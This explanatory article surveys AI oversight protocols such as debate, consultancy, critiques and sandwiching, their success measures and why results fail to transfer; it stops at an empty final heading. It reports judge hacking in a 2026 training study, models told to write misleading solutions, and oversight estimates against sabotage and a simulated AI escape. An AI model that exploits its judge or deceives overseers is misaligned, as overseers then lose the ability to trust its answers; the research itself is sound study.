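# Why results about one AI oversight protocol often do not carry over to others

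## Oversight protocols and how they are tested

Scalable oversight is the problem of accurately supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. The problem arises from how developers train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by having it answer questions, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores come from people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from another model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), and whoever gives them has to tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model writes proofs that its supervisor cannot follow, the supervisor still has to reward the correct proofs and reject the wrong ones, without being able to check them directly.

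An oversight protocol sets the rules by which a weaker judge, either a person or a model, evaluates the answers or arguments of a stronger model, called the agent. The rules cover who speaks, in what order, what the judge sees, and who is rewarded for what. Researchers have proposed several protocols, and the best known is debate, in which two agents argue against each other in front of the judge. Most experiments concern debate, and their results often do not carry over to other protocols, for reasons that depend on who argues for what and on what the experimenters count as success.

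### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model solve competition-style mathematics problems and asked a weaker model, the judge, whether each final answer was right. They asked the judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. The training algorithm then shifted the model towards responses that earned higher rewards. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in this training, because they wanted to imitate tasks for which nobody has an answer key.

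The reward in this loop depends on the judge's opinion of a solution, not on whether the solution is correct. If the judge makes random mistakes, training averages them out. But if the judge consistently favours, say, solutions that sound confident, a confident wrong solution outscores a hesitant right one, and the model learns to sound confident. When a single model faced the judge, Kenton and colleagues saw the reward keep rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. This is called judge hacking, where an agent wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

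Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas the second only withholds a reward. A protocol that makes the judge better at catching wrong answers can therefore be more useful for training than its effect on the judge's overall accuracy suggests.

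### One question under five protocols

Suppose a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and then takes 20% off the new price. Is the coat now (A) back at its original price or (B) 4% cheaper? The answer is B, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but A sounds right and a judge in a hurry may well choose it. The first four protocols below are defined as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

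Under direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options. No agent takes part, so this is a baseline rather than an oversight protocol. Comparing oversight protocols with it shows whether hearing from a stronger model helps the judge.

Assigned consultancy adds one agent, the consultant, which must defend an answer chosen by coin toss. If the coin lands on A, the wrong answer, the consultant might argue that a rise of 20% and a cut of 20% cancel because they are equal and opposite. The judge reads the question, the options and this argument, and can question the consultant over several rounds before choosing. It never sees the consultant's private reasoning, in which the model may have worked out that B is correct. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending each answer. They meant this to simulate a worst case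 of RLHF, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it chose itself. On the coat question, a strong model would pick B, and the judge would read a sound argument for it. The judge sees one question and one advocate in both forms of consultancy, but the forms differ in how often the advocate is right. It is right half the time when a coin picks the answer, and as often as the model itself is right when the model picks. In the 2024 experiments, the model chose correctly on 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions without a source and 71% of questions with images.

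An assigned debate gives each of two agents, usually copies of one model, a side to defend before a judge, who reads both arguments. For example, the question might be whether a coat returns to its original price after a 20% rise and then a 20% cut. Alice argues that it does because the two changes cancel. Bob argues that it ends up cheaper because the cut applies to the raised price, so a £100 coat goes up to £120, then loses £24, which leaves £96. One debater always has the right answer to defend, and gains by finding the one step that the judge can verify. The standard 2024 version ran for three rounds, with the agents writing simultaneously or in turn. In an open variant, one debater picks its side and the opponent gets the other.

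In proposer-critic debate, one agent, the proposer, writes its own answer instead of defending one of two options. Another agent criticises it, and the judge rules on whether it is correct. If the proposer writes that the price is unchanged, the judge also reads the critic's reply that it is £96. If the proposer is right, the critic's rules matter a lot. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, so both agents may tell the judge the same thing. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's score is the share of votes the proposer does not get, so it is 0.25 when the proposer gets 0.75. They tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but under this scoring the critic still does better when the judge rejects a correct answer.

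The judge's task changes too. A judge who chooses between A and B in shuffled order has no consistent reason to favour either, but one who rules on a single proposal can get into the habit of saying yes. Elasky and colleagues found that judges in a consultancy tended to do this.

### The original debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A human supervisor can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. For other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot give a demonstration but can recognise a good performance, so their approval can serve as the reward. Still other tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. Another system might point out those flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed and need criticism in turn, and so on. The paper proposes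 that two agents play out this exchange of criticisms as a game.

In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins and the other loses. The agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs did. The protocol depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent's best strategy may be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

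Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument about the two places, but it is informative because either agent would have made a better point if there had been one.

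"AI safety via debate" estimates how much a limited judge could gain from debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H, whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent can give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can solve problems in NP, where the answer is yes when some x exists for which H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent can reply with y, the first agent wins only if it has an x that H accepts for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

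Counting the primes below a very large number shows the mechanism. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If the overall total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and Bob picks again. A range of about a trillion numbers shrinks to a single number in about forty rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that one number is prime.

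The theorem is specific to debate. A lone consultant has no opponent to pick out the false half, so the same reasoning gets consultancy only as far as NP. The result also assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, without expecting real training to reach that far. In their one small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The contest raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

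### Protocols that researchers test less often

The protocol most similar to debate is model-written critique, in which a model lists the faults it finds in an answer and a person reads the list before judging the answer. Elasky and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invent problems.

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check. The training is meant to make the reasoning legible more than to make the conclusions true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites evidence that this training also makes solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

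Iterated amplification builds the training signal for a hard question without a contest, by combining answers to easier subquestions. The supervisor therefore never has to judge the hard question as a whole.

Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making* (2020). The protocol uses two models. One predicts what a person will end up believing, and the other looks for the statement most likely to change that prediction. The models take turns until the prediction stops changing, and developers then keep the predictor and discard the other model. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to systems made of several language models.

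In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will generalise past the weaker model's mistakes. The two models do not converse, and the weaker one never reads an argument, so the strong model, unlike a debater, has no judge to persuade.

### The usual experiment and sandwiching

To test whether a protocol helps, experimenters have to know the right answers. They therefore usually take questions with an answer key, use a weak model as the judge and a strong one as the agent, run the protocol, and measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the key. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues did this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, reducing multiple-choice questions to the right option and one wrong one. Its agents were Gemini 1.5 Pro and its weakest judge was Gemma 7B, both now outdated.

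Researchers still use this design. In 2026 Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro on logic puzzles. The judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, and the agent solved 62.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the same design to compare debate with a protocol in which the agents cooperate, and adds two baselines, a judge working alone and a pair of consultants who write independently. The 2024 study and the one by Elasky and colleagues were inference-time tests, meaning that the researchers prompted models to play their roles and did not train them on the verdicts.

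The gap between judge and agent can be in information or in ability. In a hidden-text task, the agents can read a story or article that the judge cannot see, and they argue by quoting from it. In a visible task, like the coat question, the judge sees everything the agents see but is less able.

This design derives from sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers cannot test the supervision of systems that outperform every human before such systems exist, so they choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts then use the protocol under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts compare the result with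 what the model does under their own careful supervision. The non-experts have a capable assistant they cannot trust and no sure way to check it, as everyone may one day, but here the experts can find out whether it fooled them. The aim is a protocol that works on the first attempt, before any expert has corrected the result.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways for their first trial. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 questions, one group on specialist exams and the other on a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. The design requires that the humans lack something the model can supply, so the researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well unaided (84% on the exams against 57% for the others, and 89% on the story against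 49%). With help from an unreliable 2022 assistant, the remaining participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

Later experiments simplified the setup further. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the common substitute, in which a judge who has not read a story plays the non-expert and someone who has read it plays the expert. The 2024 study then replaced the human non-experts with weaker models to save money and time. The result is a form of sandwiching in which an answer key replaces the experts and a small model replaces the laypeople. This makes the experiment cheaper to repeat, but it assumes that a small model makes the same kinds of mistakes as an uninformed person. Suitable questions are also running out. When Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for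 their study, they found that models had already saturated most of them or that the labels were noisy. Some experiments still use people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to non-experts who direct a coding model towards software they could neither fully specify nor check.

### Training signal or decision aid

Irving and colleagues conceived debate as a training method. Once trained, the model can answer without a debate. But a person may also want help with a single answer from a model that will not be trained on the result. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish between using a protocol to train a model, so that honesty is its best policy, and using it to catch a trained model when it says something false. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) similarly distinguishes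 teaching a model the right behaviour from checking that a trained model has it, and argues that the subject should centre on learning.

Zhang and colleagues study the decision aid, using the example of a conference organiser with a schedule that a model calls free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records, so a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however well the model argues. With 50 requirements and a single conflict, one check misses the problem 98% of the time, and fifty independent random checks still miss it about 36% of the time. *Human–AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a simpler kind of aid, in which paid raters checked factual claims while seeing different portions of an AI's output. Such help can fail for reasons unrelated to training. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes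 how hard it is to assist people who already have the output of a system they know is usually right.

A judge's verdicts can be useful as a decision aid but useless as a training signal. Suppose a judge in an open consultancy believes everything the consultant says, and the consultant is right 84% of the time. Decisions based on the verdicts will then be 84% accurate, which may be far better than the judge could manage alone. But the verdicts can't train the model to prefer right answers, because right and wrong answers get the same full reward. Training needs true answers to get more reward than false ones, a gap that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the agent score difference. That gap also has to persist after the agent has spent thousands of rounds learning what the judge will accept, whereas someone using a decision aid sees only the answers a finished model gives.

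The two uses also differ in how much human time each verdict can take. A person can spend an hour on one important decision, but training needs so many verdicts that Irving and colleagues already expected a model to imitate the human judge for most of them. So far the evidence on the training use comes from research experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

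## What it means for a result to carry over to another protocol

Suppose judges answer 80% of questions correctly after reading debates and 65% after hearing a consultant. A developer who wants a model to write critiques instead might hope to reuse the experiment's accuracy figures, its ranking of the two protocols, the mechanism behind the result or the experimental method.

The 80% figure is the least useful part of the result. It depends on how hard the questions were, how many options each one had and how capable the judge was. Even on the same questions, the developer has no reason to expect a judge using critiques to reach 80%.

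A ranking, such as "debate beats consultancy", holds up better than a score, because harder questions usually lower the scores of both protocols. But it covers only the protocols that the experimenters tested. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the cooperative protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, with the same judges and the same questions. Debate's earlier wins over consultancy did not indicate how it would compare with the cooperative protocol.

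A mechanism is an explanation of why a protocol helps. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. That explanation might apply to any protocol with a critic, but they warn that it does not translate cleanly to assigned debate. This may be because their critic decides whether to agree with the proposer, so its decision is some evidence about the answer. In an assigned debate, the experimenter decides who defends which answer, so the judge learns nothing from a debater's position.

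An experimental method is a procedure that anyone can run on any protocol. It can carry over perfectly while every number and ranking changes.

Whether a result about debate carries over to another protocol is a separate question from whether it holds for debate on other tasks, with other models or with other judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) noted that debate had improved accuracy when debaters knew things the judge did not, but that the gains had not yet extended to settings where both sides had similar information. Elasky and colleagues have since found gains on tasks where the judge can see the material, for three of the five pairs of models they tried. Both findings are about debate, and even if debate helped on every task and with every judge, a developer would still know nothing about critiques. Conversely, an explanation of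 why critics help might hold for several protocols, but only on code.

### The case against generalising from debate experiments

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier experiments on debate "are not generalizable to other protocols". They are referring to five studies from 2023 and 2024, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, which measured how much more accurate judges were with debate than with assigned consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that debate did better in those comparisons, but they object mainly that the same method can give a misleading score when researchers apply it to other protocols.

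The argument rests on the assumption that the purpose of a protocol is to make honesty the model's best policy. This is a choice of goal, so neither logic nor experiment can establish it. Someone who only wants help with a single decision could reasonably reject it and care only about accuracy.

Judge accuracy can be high even when a protocol gives the agent no incentive to answer correctly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, an open consultancy in which the judge believes everything. The judge is exactly as accurate as the agent, but the protocol rewards right and wrong answers alike. Its accuracy in practice depends on the agent, and would be very high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. With a weak judge and a strong agent,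 OpenTrust would have higher judge accuracy than almost any protocol in which the judge exercised some judgement. Better models make the problem worse, because the agent is right more often.

When two copies of a model argue simultaneously for opposite answers, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy the experimenter treats as the agent under test. The more credence the judge gives the true side, the less it gives the false one, so accuracy also measures how far the protocol favours truth. A consultant produces one transcript when it defends the true answer and a different one when it defends the false answer, and a gullible judge may believe both. It follows mathematically that accuracy is a sound measure for simultaneous debate but not for the consultancy that the debate studies compared it with.

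The choice of baseline is another problem. A judge working alone gets less information than one who hears from a stronger model, and a judge in an assigned consultancy hears only the wrong side half the time. So beating either baseline does not show how debate compares with serious alternatives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this a "sufficing" result, meaning that it shows debate can beat a weak baseline. How weak the baseline is depends on the models and questions in the experiment.

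Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' remedy is to define a protocol as any program that calls the agent, possibly several times, and then asks the judge for a probability. Researchers can then find any protocol's agent score difference by running it twice, with the agent arguing once for the truth and once for the falsehood, instead of guessing which side it would choose. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this method relies on an empirical assumption of its own, that a model instructed to be honest or dishonest behaves roughly as a really honest or dishonest one would.

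The criticism of judge accuracy therefore rests mostly on logic, and no new model can overturn it. It is a good reason not to rank dissimilar protocols by judge accuracy, but it does not show that the findings about debate were wrong or that nothing learned from debate could apply to other protocols.

### From one difference to another

Better measurement would not always show whether a result carries over. Suppose researchers find, with a flawless metric, that debate beats consultancy by 15 points. On the same questions, critiques might beat consultancy by 25 points, match it, or lose to it. The experiment can't rule out any of these outcomes because its judges never read critiques.

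To predict how well critiques would work from debate's 15-point advantage over consultancy, researchers need to know what produced that advantage and whether critiques share it. Perhaps the debaters quoted from a text that the judge could not see. Then a critic who can read the text should help too, and a critic who cannot may be useless. Or perhaps debate helped little, and the gap arose because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Then almost any protocol, including critiques, would beat consultancy.

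Statisticians call the general problem transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it as a licence to apply the causal effects found in an experiment to a new population where researchers can only observe. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. With invented figures, suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. If a quarter of the people in Los Angeles are older, it helps 15% of them overall. If half the people in New York are older, the prediction there is 20%. In symbols,

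P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z, the asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that the researchers gave the treatment instead of merely observing who took it.

The calculation is valid only if the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily such an assumption fails. Suppose the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their age, and these skills differ between the two cities. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers differ in skill because they differ in age, the researchers have to adjust the result. The same data fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ as well as how much.

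Applying a debate result to a new mix of questions is like applying a result from Los Angeles to New York, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's example. A researcher who has measured debate's effect separately for hidden-text and visible tasks can reweight those effects for the new mix, provided that nothing else has changed. Moving from debate to critiques changes the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim's examples concern populations, but they quote an older definition, by Campbell and Stanley (1963), that also covers whether an effect extends to other treatments and measurements. Reweighting can't estimate the effect of an untested treatment, so a researcher needs a reason to think that the old and new treatments work through the same mechanism.

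Elasky and colleagues give a reason to expect results about proposer-critic debate to carry over to critiques, at least on code and logic puzzles and without training. When they removed the rebuttal rounds from the debate, so that the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement, the judge did no worse. A single independent critique delivered most of the benefit of the whole debate. They did not study what rebuttals might add in training. Their finding does not support predictions about market making, which has no critic giving a verdict of its own.

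### Different protocols, different measures of success

Results about different protocols would be hard to compare even if they all used the same measure, but research on each protocol has developed its own. The studies that established these measures date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so the measures matter more here than the scores.

Researchers usually measure critiques by the number of flaws people find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. People with a model's help found about 50% more flaws than people without it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should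 mention. Raters then scored critiques on whether they caught the known bug, missed anything serious or invented problems, and on how helpful they were overall. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs but also to invent more.

The measure for prover-verifier games is legibility, or how easily people can check a solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller verifier. They sometimes told the large model to be helpful and sometimes to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. They also measured how accurately and quickly human contractors could judge whether a solution was sound, with a limit of 45 seconds. When the researchers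 trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. Training with the game kept solutions legible, but the model got fewer answers right than when it was trained only for correctness. The training relied on an answer key, which developers lack in the cases that scalable oversight is meant for. Kirchner and colleagues consider their set-up closer to consultancy than to debate, because the verifier never sees both sides at once.

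*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure called performance gap recovered. It compares three models: a weak supervisor, a strong model trained on the weak one's labels, and a strong model trained on correct labels. If they score 60%, 75% and 90%, the second model has recovered half of the gap between the other two, (75 − 60) / (90 − 60). With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

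Sandwiching measures how well non-experts do with a model's help. On the specialist exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model.

The table, a historical one, sets out what it would take to turn each measure into another.

| Protocol and study | Measure of success | What a conversion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of summaries, Saunders and colleagues | Flaws that people find with and without help | For judge accuracy: a mix of sound and flawed summaries, and a verdict on each. A longer list of flaws does not show that people reject the right summaries. |
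| Critiques of code, McAleese and colleagues | Known bugs caught, problems invented, raters' preferences | For judge accuracy: correct programs alongside the tampered ones, and a decision to accept or reject each. The inserted bugs already supply half of the answer key. |
| Prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues | Accuracy and speed of people with 45 seconds per solution | For agent score difference: the verifier's score for correct solutions minus its score for deliberately wrong ones, on the same problems. |
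| Weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues | Share of the performance gap recovered | For judge accuracy: no conversion, since no judge rules on an argument. The reverse is possible: train a strong model on the verdicts from debates and compute the gap it recovers. |
| Sandwiching with plain chat, Bowman and colleagues | Accuracy of non-experts with help | For performance gap recovered: train one copy of a model on the non-experts' answers and another on the experts' answers, then compare them. |

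Results from one protocol cannot be converted into another's measure by arithmetic alone. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the exam questions, estimated that a committee of experts would score 90%. By the formula for performance gap recovered, the non-experts with a chatbot recovered (75.4 − 57.2) / (90 − 57.2), or 55%, of the gap. This is close to the half that GPT-4 recovered, but it measures how well people answered questions with a chatbot's help, while GPT-4's figure measures what a model learned from bad labels. Nobody trained a model on the non-experts' answers, so their 55% is no evidence that such training would recover anything.

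Sometimes a conversion loses what makes a protocol interesting. The framework of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues includes the case of a model that is rewarded for agreeing with a judge who never hears from it. Weak-to-strong training fits that description, so its agent score difference would be the same as that of a judge working alone. But the appeal of weak-to-strong training is that the strong model may end up better than the labels it learned from, and a measure of the reward can't detect that.

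Recent work has not settled on a common measure either. In 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reported accuracy, while Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. They argued that accuracy would distort comparisons between protocols because some protocols make judges more inclined to agree. If a model solves 74% of problems, a judge who approves every answer is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

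### Methods and guarantees that cover more than one protocol

Researchers had a general method for testing oversight protocols before Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed theirs. Bowman and colleagues wrote that sandwiching is "appropriate with any technique for scalable oversight", and their candidates included plain chat, debate, market making and critique. They thought debate and market making were especially suited to sandwiching because both push a model to argue misleadingly, which gives the non-experts a harder and more realistic test. Burns and colleagues also suggest that their set-up could be used to compare oversight methods.

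This is a good reply to the criticism that the field lacked a general method. In the full version of sandwiching, the experts' final grade does not depend on who argued for what. Even the simplified trial has some protection against OpenTrust. Participants scored 75.4% on the exam questions. If they had believed everything the model told them, they would have done no better than the model, whose best score was 65.6%. But Bowman and colleagues tested only plain chat, and a general method can rank protocols only after researchers have run it on each one. They also did not retrain the model in the simplified trial, so the trial can't show whether the model would have received more reward for being honest.

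In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied one method to four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game. They had models play sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as the system being overseen, and rated each model in each role from its wins and losses, as in chess. From these ratings they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The method carried over to all four games, but the estimates differed more than fivefold. These estimates are not a fair ranking of the protocols, because the games differ in their tasks as well as their rules. For example, random guessing is right half the time for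 a judge choosing between two debaters, but a fifth of the time for a villager accusing one of five other players.

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Its main evidence is a theory of training rather than test scores. They argue that if debate training brings the agents close to equilibrium, where neither could do better by playing differently, and if the best play is honest, then the agents will be honest in all but a small share of cases. Further training during use should keep that share small, and the setting must tolerate a few errors. They wrote the argument for a new form of debate in which one agent breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, but they expect its structure to suit other protocols.

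An argument of this kind does not rely on experimental accuracy figures, so the objections about judge accuracy and weak baselines do not affect it. However, only its outline carries over to another protocol. Someone has to prove again for each protocol that honest play is the best strategy and that agents with realistic computing power can find it. Irving and colleagues' result already differed between protocols, since debate reached PSPACE and a lone consultant only NP. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the formal guarantees for debate and single-agent protocols also give people only a small role. An efficient algorithm does the checking and consults a person on a few points. These guarantees do not cover someone who reads a whole transcript and decides whom to believe.

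The theory also assumes that agents do not avoid winning strategies during training to keep those strategies from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues say that no one knows how to ensure this, and they do not think their sketch can currently support a strong safety argument. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory's guarantees apply only once training has converged, so experiments that merely prompt models to debate cannot test them.

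Another condition is that people reliably reward correct answers to the small questions they judge at the end of a debate. Only experiments can show whether they do, and a result might well carry over, because any other protocol that gave the same people the same questions would depend on the same judgements.

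## Judge accuracy and the agent score difference

Judge accuracy depends on both how well the judge resists false arguments and how often the agent makes them. Under OpenTrust, the protocol whose judge believes everything, it depends only on how often the agent makes false arguments. If a developer trained the agent on this judge's verdicts, or replaced it with a model that had a reason to deceive, accuracy could fall sharply without any change in the judge.

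To separate the two quantities, researchers can run a protocol twice on the same question. On the coat question, where the price ends up 4% lower, the agent argues for the truth in one run. Call the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer p(true). In the other run the agent argues that the price is unchanged, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to this false answer. If these probabilities are the same on every question and the agent argues for the truth on a share w of them, the judge's average probability on the truth is

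w × p(true) + (1 − w) × (1 − p(false)).

This is the expected accuracy of a judge whose verdicts follow these probabilities. The protocol and the judge determine p(true) and p(false). The share w depends on the agent, unless the experimenter assigns the sides.

Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.9 to whatever answer a lone consultant argues for, whether or not it is correct. In a debate, the same judge assigns probability 0.7 to the correct answer. The open consultant in this example is right 88% of the time, as in the 2024 reading tests.

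| Protocol | Share of questions on which the agent argues for the truth | Expected accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open consultancy | 88% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Debate | Always one debater on each side | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Judge accuracy is ten points higher in open consultancy than in debate, even though the consultancy judge cannot tell a true argument from a false one. Consultancy has the higher accuracy whenever the consultant is right more than 75% of the time. On the 12% of questions where the consultant defends a wrong answer, the judge gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.7 in debate. These questions are rare, so they have little effect on average accuracy.

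### What the agent earns for each side

The last column of the table uses the measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed. They score the agent in each run by the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer the agent argued for. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

The ASD is positive when the agent scores higher by arguing for the truth than by lying, and negative when the reverse holds. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so the ASD is 0 no matter how honest the model is. The share w does not appear in the formula, so assigned and open consultancy with the same judge have the same ASD.

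The two probabilities come from different runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the example, the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to the true answer after hearing it defended, and also 0.9 to the false answer after hearing that one defended.

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, they do add up to 1, because the judge reads the same transcript in both runs. So p(false) = 1 − p(true), and

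ASD = log [p(true) / (1 − p(true))].

The agent score difference (ASD) is the log-odds the judge assigns to the true answer. It rises whenever p(true) rises, so on any one question the judge's score and the ASD rank simultaneous debates in the same order. In the example, the ASD is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

The equivalence does not hold if one debater is stronger or speaks last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that when debaters took turns, the judge heavily favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. An experimenter who has debaters take turns has to run each question in both orders and average the results.

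Averaging over many questions can also make the two measures rank debates differently. A debate that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.35 on the rest has an average probability of 0.67 and an average ASD of about 1.99. A debate that gives the truth 0.7 every time has a higher average probability but an ASD of only 0.85, because the logarithm gives a lot of weight to near-certainty.

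A version of the ASD based on the Brier score avoids this. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the judge's probabilities for both answers, which comes to 2(1 − p)² for an answer with probability p. Taking its negative as the agent's score gives

Brier ASD = 2(1 − p(false))² − 2(1 − p(true))².

The Brier agent score difference (ASD) runs from −2 to 2. For simultaneous debate it simplifies to 4p(true) − 2, where p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer, so its average depends only on the average of p(true). In the example, the Brier ASD is 0.80 for debate and 0 for consultancy.

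### Weighting the two sides by the agent's incentives

An untrained model's choice of side reflects its habits. Training changes those habits in whichever direction the reward points. To allow for this, researchers can weight the two runs by the agent's propensity to argue for each side. If s(true) and s(false) are its scores in the two runs, a standard weight of this kind is

w(true) = e^(β s(true)) / (e^(β s(true)) + e^(β s(false))),

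with w(false) = 1 − w(true). The number β expresses how strongly the agent responds to reward. At β = 0 it picks sides by coin toss, and at very large values it always takes the side that earns more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues set β to 1 in their published results.

The expected agent score is w(true) s(true) + w(false) s(false). It measures how much approval the agent can win overall, so it reflects persuasiveness rather than honesty. OpenTrust gives every agent the highest possible expected score. Using the same weights in the accuracy formula gives the accuracy the judge would have with an agent that followed its incentives.

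Suppose the consultant's false arguments are slightly more convincing than its true ones, so that the judge believes a false argument with probability 0.92 and a true one with probability 0.90. The ASD is then only about −0.02. With an untrained consultant that is right 88% of the time, the judge's expected accuracy is 80%. At β = 50, the consultant argues for the truth only a quarter of the time, and expected accuracy falls to 29%. But in the debate, an agent free to choose its side would argue for the truth 99% of the time at β = 5. The judge in that debate would still assign the truth a probability of only 0.7, but training would have achieved its purpose of teaching the agent to be honest.

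Real training is much more complicated than this formula. Still, high initial accuracy cannot rule out outcomes like the judge hacking that Kenton and colleagues observed in 2026.

### Where accuracy misleads less

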